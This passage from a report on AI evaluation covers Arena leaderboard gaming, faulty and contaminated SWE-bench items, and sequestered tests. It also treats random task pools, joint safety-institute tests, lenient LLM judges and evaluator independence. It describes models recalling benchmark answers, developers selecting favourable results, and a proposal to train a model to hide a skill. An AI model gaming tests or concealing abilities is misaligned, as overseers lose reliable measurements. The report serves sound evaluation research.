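Chatbot Arena, now named Arena, was meant to be hard to game because it has no fixed questions. A user types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between two models.

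Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rivals' models and learning that some companies were privately testing several unreleased models on Arena.

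"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted the private models on Arena by collecting random contests from January to March 2025 and working out which developer each unnamed model belonged to. It found 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of models they decided not to release.

Testing many models privately and publishing only the best score inflates that score even if the models are identical. After 2,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points (counting each vote as a win or a loss against opponents of known strength). The highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 16 points, or two standard errors, above its true rating. If the models differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters actually prefer.

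Singh and colleagues simulated that second effect, but their figures conflict. They report in one place that 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another that 20 variants add about 50. Their live experiments are better evidence. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about one standard error, as expected for identical models, and the 38-point gap is a little over two. Two pairs are too few to estimate how much a typical developer gained.

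Private testing also gave developers more data. Developers that host their own models see every prompt that Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. One month's prompts helped predict the next month's, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 recurred word for word in January.

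To measure the effect of that data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each copy on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
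| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU stayed roughly flat. This is close to the hypothetical developer's choice, except that MMLU tests factual knowledge, which nobody would expect chat data to improve. The gain was narrow, but people who ask questions like those Arena users ask might still find the third model more useful.

Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, which is that a company can test dozens of models and quietly drop the ones that do badly. According to the news site The Decoder, the operators also disputed that entering more variants automatically gives an advantage. Arena later argued that any selection bias fades quickly as new votes come in, and promised to state that every developer may test several variants before release.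 It also promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, to label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The operators are right that the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. If the 16 points of luck came from 2,000 early votes and Arena counted these together with 2,000 new ones, about 8 points would remain when the label came off, and later votes would reduce that further. But a developer that tested ten identical variants would gain about 12 points from luck and get no label. More votes also don't stop a developer from picking whichever variant suits Arena's voters best. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, which would have addressed both problems.

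According to LMArena, as the operators then called themselves, a later version of the rules, dated September 2025, limits the ranking to generally available models and records changes of method in a public log. The limit matters because Singh and colleagues had found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

### SWE-bench Verified and its repairs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes all of the project's tests, which the model has no access to.

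Some of the reports in SWE-bench were vague, and some of its tests rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 items, and kept 500. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of model releases, although developers ran it in different ways.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too strict. For example, the tests for one item from the pylint project reject any fix that doesn't include a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task.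 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. The description of one item from the sympy project covers one bug, but its tests cover three.

The audited items were the ones o3 struggled with, so faults are probably rarer in the other 362, but the 82 faulty items still make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so leading models were competing for the last few points on a test where faulty items caused many of the remaining failures.

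Some models did have information that the tasks did not give them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These items are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by about that much in those six months. The tests for one item required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it.

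OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every item for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or details of the task for some items. Gemini did so when given only an item's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks, and staff read the strongest cases.

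This is good evidence that all three models had seen part of the benchmark, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without a count of affected items for each model. OpenAI was also judging a test on which its own models competed, but the items are public, so anyone can confirm the fault in the pylint task. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed".

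OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Under the same kind of questioning, models reproduced much less of it from memory, and none could reproduce a complete fix. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of this benchmark. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

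If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. This is partly because some faults make a task too easy. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Overly strict tests have the opposite effect on scores, so the average can look reasonable even when many individual marks are wrong.

In 2024, three engineers reviewed each SWE-bench item, but they still missed faults. Later auditors had an advantage because they could start from strong models' failed attempts and look for the causes. Some faults may only become visible after a benchmark has been in use for a while, and by then many organisations may have adopted it as a standard.

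### Tests that developers never see

In a sequestered test, developers do not see the items, and someone else runs the test. NIST has tested face recognition this way for about two decades, and in July 2026 it began a similar programme for AI models in general, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply unpublished datasets, each with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring.

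AITE starts with models that take images and text and reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists tests in three fields:

| Field | What the test is for | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Tuning tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Checking variants in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost (a weighted count of misses and false alarms) |

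With 10,000 trials, the standard error of the genomics result is at most half a percentage point, much smaller than on GPQA Diamond. NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it, so a developer can't enter many models and reveal only the best. Singh and colleagues wanted the same rule for Arena.

But AITE is small and new. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, it launched with results from a single example model, its first evaluations would start in August, and participation is voluntary. Developers whose models would do badly can therefore stay away. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, since the programme has so few. A score on quantum dots is well protected from contamination, but it is little evidence of whether a model can write software or give medical advice.

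Test items are also harder to keep secret when the candidates are language models rather than people. Students forget most exam questions, and few pass on the rest. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every item in full and could record the items and train on them later. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter protection than school exams. Scale AI, which sells training data and also runs private leaderboards, tries to address this by excluding models that may already have seen its prompts. In effect, each item is secure for only one use per developer, unless the evaluator can run the model on its own machines.

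### Replacing the items

If leaks are inevitable, evaluators can keep writing new questions. LiveBench, for example, adds some every month based on recent material. Each update costs money and makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, and that comparison is what made a shared benchmark useful.

Suppose a model scores 80 on last year's version of a test and 70 on this year's. A newer model is tested only on this year's version and scores 75. If the new version is 10 points harder, the newer model would have scored about 85 on the old one. But if the older model was trained on some of last year's questions, part of its 10-point drop comes from losing that advantage, and the newer model's equivalent score on the old version would be below 85. Evaluators can get a better estimate by running several models on both versions, but they must do so before developers withdraw the older models.

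Singh and colleagues show in a simulation how a changing test can distort a ranking. Four models compete in 2,000 contests, and the mix of tasks shifts halfway through. If one model retires at that point, the final order of the others changes, because their old results against it still count even though they came from a different mix of tasks. On Arena, 205 of the 243 models had stopped receiving a meaningful number of contests, while the official list of retired models had 47 names.

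Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, even without gaming. This is called saturation. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, the few items they miss are often faulty, and chance or contamination can decide their ranking. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, while NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks still had no final version after ten months. A standards body that took that long to approve a particular test could easily finish after the test had saturated. Standards bodies are probably better off agreeing on how to build, check and retire tests than on which test to use.

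### Random draws from a private pool

Evaluators can also draw tasks at random from a large pool for each evaluation. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between one evaluator and one developer. It assumes a fixed set of tasks that matter to society, each weighted by how often it comes up in real use. The evaluator wants the model to do well on the weighted average but knows about only some of the tasks. The developer also knows about only some, possibly including some that the evaluator doesn't.

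The evaluator announces how it will score models and select tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws tasks from a pool and publishes the score. The developer cares only about the published score. It doesn't know which tasks are in the pool but has beliefs about which might be.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool can give it a reason to. Suppose customers need help with coding, mathematics, law and medicine, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and mathematics. A developer that thinks any of the four could come up will work on all of them.

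The result depends on that belief. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task, and D measures how far the developer's beliefs are from society's real needs (0 if they match, 1 if they have nothing in common). The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee means something only when D is below a quarter. A developer that expected only coding and mathematics, each with a 50% chance, when all four fields matter equally, would have a D of 0.5. The guarantee would then be empty, and the developer would ignore law and medicine just as it would with a public test.

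The secret also leaks as the evaluator repeats the test. Each round shows the developer k more tasks, and it gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Even for a developer that starts with correct beliefs, the bound after t rounds is

4 × B × kt / (kt + F)

where F is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, the guarantee runs out after 33 rounds if the evaluator uses 4 tasks a round, and after 4 rounds if it uses 32. Using fewer tasks protects the secret but makes the scores noisier, since the variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/k.

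Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep using user complaints, failure reports and audits to find what its pool of tasks is missing, and add it. They tested this on simulated developers, using skills estimated from 48 models' answers to 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. The loss grew steadily over 200 rounds without corrections to the pool, but with them it rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the pool, which they note is how many benchmarks work now.

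The proofs cover a developer with no competitors or customers, whose beliefs nobody has measured, so AI Evaluation Digest's newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) overstates the result when it says the method would "mathematically force" developers to invest broadly. Truong and colleagues list the reliance on beliefs as a limitation, and add that getting new tasks into use is often a bigger problem than finding them. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

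### Secrecy against scrutiny

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tests, and others can check their findings for the same reason. If the benchmark had been secret, the pylint item might still be failing good fixes, and outsiders would see only that models rarely solved it. Even with public items, the benchmark was withdrawn 18 months after its release. A hidden test has fewer readers, so its faults are likely to last longer.

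In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose much the same division as *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They would keep the questions, answers and marking rules secret, and publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose owner keeps its current questions confidential but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

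Publishing an account of how a test was built would help outsiders judge whether it measures the right thing. It would help less with finding faults in individual items, since OpenAI's account of how it built SWE-bench Verified, with three expert reviews per item, would have reassured most readers. An evaluator can partly make up for this by publishing retired items, so that others can audit last year's test, or by letting an outside reviewer see the current test in confidence.

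Keeping a test secret also gives its owner power over the results. Scale AI sells training data to some of the developers it ranks, and that data may resemble its hidden tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mostly private set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that this deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. A hidden test that one developer can see is worse than a public one, because other developers can't prepare for it and readers may assume that nobody could.

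The owner of a hidden test can now use agents to do more of the checking without showing the items to anyone else. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents and a supervising researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. The agents missed more of the thin tests, which let bad fixes through. That is a serious weakness in a check on gaming, but an evaluator that can't afford five engineers per task could still catch most of the faults this way.

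## Checking evaluators against one another, and rules on who evaluates

When a test is secret, readers have to trust whoever runs it. Fields such as chemistry reduce the need for trust by having several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results, and by having outside assessors check each laboratory's competence. AI evaluators have begun to compare results too, but developers still decide which outsiders test their unreleased models, and for how long.

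### Splitting up the spread

When several laboratories measure the same sample, their own errors spread the results between laboratories, and chance spreads repeated results within each one. Statisticians separate the two using variance, the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

Suppose an evaluator who repeats a test gets scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and evaluators' long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so a single score from a randomly chosen evaluator has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Averaging 25 runs cuts the variance from repetition to 0.04, but the total only falls to 9.04. The evaluator could truthfully report a standard error of 0.2 points, even though another evaluator's score would typically differ by 3 or 4 points.

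In a joint test, several evaluators test the same model and compare their results. This reveals differences between evaluators, but not errors they all share, because a shared error shifts every result by the same amount.

### Accreditation and proficiency testing

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body check that a laboratory is impartial, has competent staff, uses suitable methods and can state how uncertain its results are. A laboratory that uses a published standard method generally has to show that it can carry out the method properly, not that the method is right.

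The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with others' where possible, usually through proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and scores each result:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser assigned to the sample, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z below −3 or above 3 is a failure.

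The weak point for language models is that the organiser has no certified value to assign and would have to use something like the median of the evaluators' results. For some purposes, an organiser could get a known value by training a model to hide a particular skill, then send the model to several evaluators and see which of them find the skill. That would test how well the evaluators elicit skills, but not whether a benchmark measures what it should.

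### The 2024 pilot

The International Network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, 2026). That autumn, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran its first joint test, on Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. The write-up (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) gives scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

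| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing, yet their first results were up to 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write.

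The variance of the three first results is 11.5. The British and American teams published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which would make the within-laboratory variance about 0.3. That is probably too high, because the margins match the standard error for drawing GSM8K's 1,319 questions at random, and all the teams used the same benchmark. So about 97% or more of the original variance came from differences between the institutes. Debugging cut the variance to 0.8. These figures are rough because they come from only three institutes.

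Proficiency scoring would have caught the problem. With the middle score of 94.8 as the assigned value and 1.5 points as the acceptable spread, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of −3.3. But if two institutes had made Singapore's mistake and scored 90, the third institute's correct score of 96 would have had a z-score of +4 and failed.

The gaps on SQuAD2.0 arose because the teams deliberately chose different prompts, not because of a bug. The American team asked the model to write out its reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The British score is therefore closer to the model's default performance, and the American score is closer to its best.

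Evaluators sometimes run different tests in evaluations described as "joint". Also in November 2024, the American and British institutes published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they had run "separate but complementary tests". Two different tests may find more problems than one, but they can't show whether either institute's scores are reproducible.

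### Ten languages and one judge

The Network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested model safety in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards). Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on all the prompts. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people who knew each language then checked its judgments.

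Human checkers found on average 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, but the main findings are about the languages and the judge, not differences between institutes.

The judge and the human checkers disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Often the reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. Japan published detailed counts for 400 replies from each model on one of the benchmarks:

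| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, replies that the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable replies, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptable replies, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |

The judge never rejected a reply that people accepted, so all its mistakes pushed the scores up. Ten laboratories using that judge could have reported about 90% and 97% and agreed almost perfectly, but all their scores would have been too high. These mistakes also shrank the gap between the two models from 13 points to 7.5.

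People found this shared error by marking the replies in a different way. But the Japanese checkers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, so these counts may understate how poorly the judge did.

Human marks aren't a certified value either. An English and a French checker saw similar replies about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French checker thought they were detailed enough to act on. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt meant to elicit illegal copying of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for that in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so a common answer key would have marked a harmless reply there as a failure.

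The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the teams agreed on the prompts in advance, which made reviewing the results faster than in the pilot. However, the British institute ran both benchmarks itself. This saved work and removed any differences between institutes, but it also meant nobody could tell whether another institute would have got the same scores.

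### Agents and their settings

In July 2025 the same countries and the EU tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two strands of this work. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Two models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

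Some disagreements were about what counts as a failure. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. Translation also introduced errors. When translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent had to use, the tool could fail. The agent's score then reflected the translation more than the agent's safety.

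In the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian institutes ran two models on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. They first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent. Each institute then varied different settings, and they analysed all the results in one statistical model.

Most settings mattered less than the teams expected. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and higher temperatures hurt only one model. One model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model had been using its tokens on approaches that weren't working. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off.

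If this holds more widely, evaluators could skip some arguments about settings and concentrate on the few that matter. But the list of variations didn't include swapping the whole scaffold, which made a large difference on CORE-Bench Hard.

### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published a bilateral test with a design that chemists would recognise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks, six from each country's institute. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last one. The notes it works from also mention possibly suing that company, and the agent has to leave this out of the summary.

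Both institutes used the same tasks, marking criteria, judge and three agent models, and ran each task ten times per model, but each built its own software and tool environment. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for doing the task correctly.

| Tasks written by | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
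| Singapore | C | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Korea | A | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Korea | B | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Korea | C | 65.4% | 50.0% |

On Singapore's tasks, model B came first in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. Its score was 23 points lower in Korea's runs, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Across six comparisons, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The three models' scores in Korea's runs were within 8 points of one another, so their order there could easily be due to chance.

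Part of the gap on Korea's tasks comes from leaving unfinished runs out of the scores. Singapore's runs had a limit of 60 steps, and the institutes excluded the 17 that reached it without finishing. None of Korea's runs ended that way. Counting the 17 runs as failures would lower model C's score in Singapore's runs from 65.4% to 56.7% and narrow its gap from 15 points to 7. Model B's gap would narrow from 8 points to 2.

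The institutes agreed much more closely on which model could do the tasks without leaking anything. Model B had the highest share of fully correct and fully safe runs on both sets of tasks in both countries, so a buyer deciding which agent to trust with company data would have chosen it from either institute's results. The other two models' shares never differed by more than 4 points between institutes.

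The two institutes still shared the tasks, the criteria and the judge, so any fault in those would have affected both. People therefore checked a tenth of the runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In one disputed run, the agent had read only the titles of some software bug reports, and the sensitive data was in the reports themselves. The judge praised this as a protective measure, but the human checker said that the agent's ability to handle the data hadn't been tested.

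### Who gets to run the test

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each of the ten members did in the three Network exercises. They found no later published exercise. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the 2025 agent test, but Singapore ran them, and Singapore's framework determined the scoring.

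This matters for accuracy as well as fairness. The judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice failures in Kiswahili but had little control over the judge. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and Canada's position suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. They recommend letting every participant access the models directly and lead at least one part of the exercise, which would also produce more independent runs to compare.

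A study of 12 African projects defines an independent evaluator as one that can choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. The evaluator must also be able to repeat its tests and keep working after a project ends. In these projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others' infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The researchers say this follows partly from their definition.

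### Rules on independence, payment and access

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, NPR reported.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, set out what independence should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Under its conditions:

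- AI companies would not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- Each company would take in several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators could publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Companies would not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators' funding would survive such results.
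- Evaluators would see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and could talk to staff in private.

Some signatories lead evaluation organisations that would benefit if developers adopted these terms, but the case for each condition doesn't depend on who makes it.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced that month, was the consulting firm Accenture. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. If that work is significant, the arrangement breaks the condition on other business. The companies didn't mention the conflict in their press releases.

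Non-profit evaluators have subtler ties to AI companies. METR takes no direct payment from these companies, but it uses their models for free and works on unreleased ones, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people are qualified to do this work.

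The letter rules out pay that depends on findings, but not fixed fees. A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator who hopes for the next contract, since the developer decides who gets it. To address this, the letter calls for funding that continues after unfavourable findings, but it doesn't specify who would provide the money.

As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 asks that outside evaluators get at least open-ended querying of the model, enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. In practice it has worked partly as a disclosure form. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI gave it four days to test Astra instead of the agreed five, and that SecureBio had narrowed its assessment. Readers benefit from knowing that the test was rushed, but the disclosure did not give SecureBio more time. A head of policy at Palisade Research,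 another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Suppose a model has a serious problem, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing it anyway. The developer needs one favourable report.

| Evaluators available | At least one passes the model | At least one finds the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% |
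| 10 | 89% | almost 100% |

Adding evaluators makes a misleading pass more likely if the developer can approach them privately and choose which report to publish, but less likely if they all publish. The last column also assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all use the same faulty judge, ten evaluators are hardly better than one.

Even if a developer hides no reports, it can learn which evaluators are strict and hire others next time. Evaluators who want the work can anticipate this, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

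Financial auditing offers some evidence that companies do this. Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often had they made the opposite choice about changing auditors. This result is only suggestive, because it depends on a statistical model of opinions that nobody gave. Companies also pay for credit ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its established rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults.

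Many non-profit AI evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, so losing a contract costs them less than it would cost an audit firm. But a listed company must have an audit, whereas an AI developer that dislikes every available evaluator can often do without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. It is hard to know how often they use it to avoid strict evaluators, because they don't have to say which ones they turned down.

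The joint tests directly support the argument that several evaluators catch more problems. Singapore's GSM8K error was found because two other institutes had run the same benchmark. The multilingual judge's leniency was found because people who spoke the languages checked it. In both cases, all participants could see one another's results, and no developer chose which ones to publish.

### Results that nobody else can repeat

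All the Network's exercises used models that outsiders could already run. The evaluations that matter most for safety often involve unreleased models or a company's internal records, which makes joint tests much harder to arrange.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster.

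METR probably learned more this way than it could have from any public benchmark, but no other evaluator can repeat the work. Readers cannot tell whether another group with the same data would have estimated a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times instead of 2. Because only one laboratory made the estimate, the between-laboratory variance in the formula is unknown.

The Forum's conditions would only partly help. They limit redactions to reasons such as intellectual property and security, but Anthropic's reason could arguably fit under either. The condition that companies bring in several evaluators is more promising, because a second group inside Anthropic could analyse the same records separately and publish whether it reached a similar estimate, even if neither group could publish the records.

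### Licences, pooled funding and common test bodies

Fathom, a non-profit, has pushed for legislation to create "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. Licensing of this kind could make conditions like the Forum's compulsory, and a regulator could withdraw the licence of an evaluator who broke them. Accreditation would check competence, as ISO/IEC 17025 does for laboratories. Both would set a minimum standard, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator that meets it. Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid it more for other services than for the audit. Strict requirements could also shut out small organisations in a field that has only a few dozen.

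Pooled funding deals with the choice of evaluator more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would assign the evaluators. The best evidence comes from pollution inspections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution.

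The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pooled money achieved without the re-measuring. Pollution is also a physical quantity that a second inspector can measure, unlike a model's dangerous abilities. For AI, the nearest equivalent to re-measuring would be a second evaluator repeating part of the work with the same access. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and there may be only a handful in fields such as biological weapons.

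The third proposal, an independent body that runs every model under one protocol, would remove both the choice of evaluator and the differences between evaluators. NIST's new testing programme, AITE, is a small voluntary version. A single body would give the most comparable scores, but there would be no other laboratory's results to check them against. If it had made Singapore's GSM8K mistake, the error would have affected every model's score, with no British or American result to reveal it.

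Such a body could guard against this by paying an outside group, chosen at random, to rebuild some of its tests from scratch each year, as Singapore and Korea did with theirs. This is expensive, but the group would only need to rebuild a sample. The body would also need access to models before release and enough time to test them. Developers currently grant both voluntarily, and a common protocol does not guarantee either.

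## How organisations agree on standards, and where they remain divided

Accreditation, licences and a common test body would all need written rules first. Several kinds of organisation already write rules for testing language models. They differ mainly in who has to agree before a document comes out and in what happens to people who ignore it.

### Who writes the rules

NIST publishes a draft, invites public comments, and revises it. NIST staff make the final decision, so no outsider can block a document. The process still isn't quick, and the draft on automated benchmarks, for example, is unfinished. Following NIST's guidance is voluntary. In 2025 NIST also began writing early versions of standards, which it calls zero drafts, as a starting point for formal committees.

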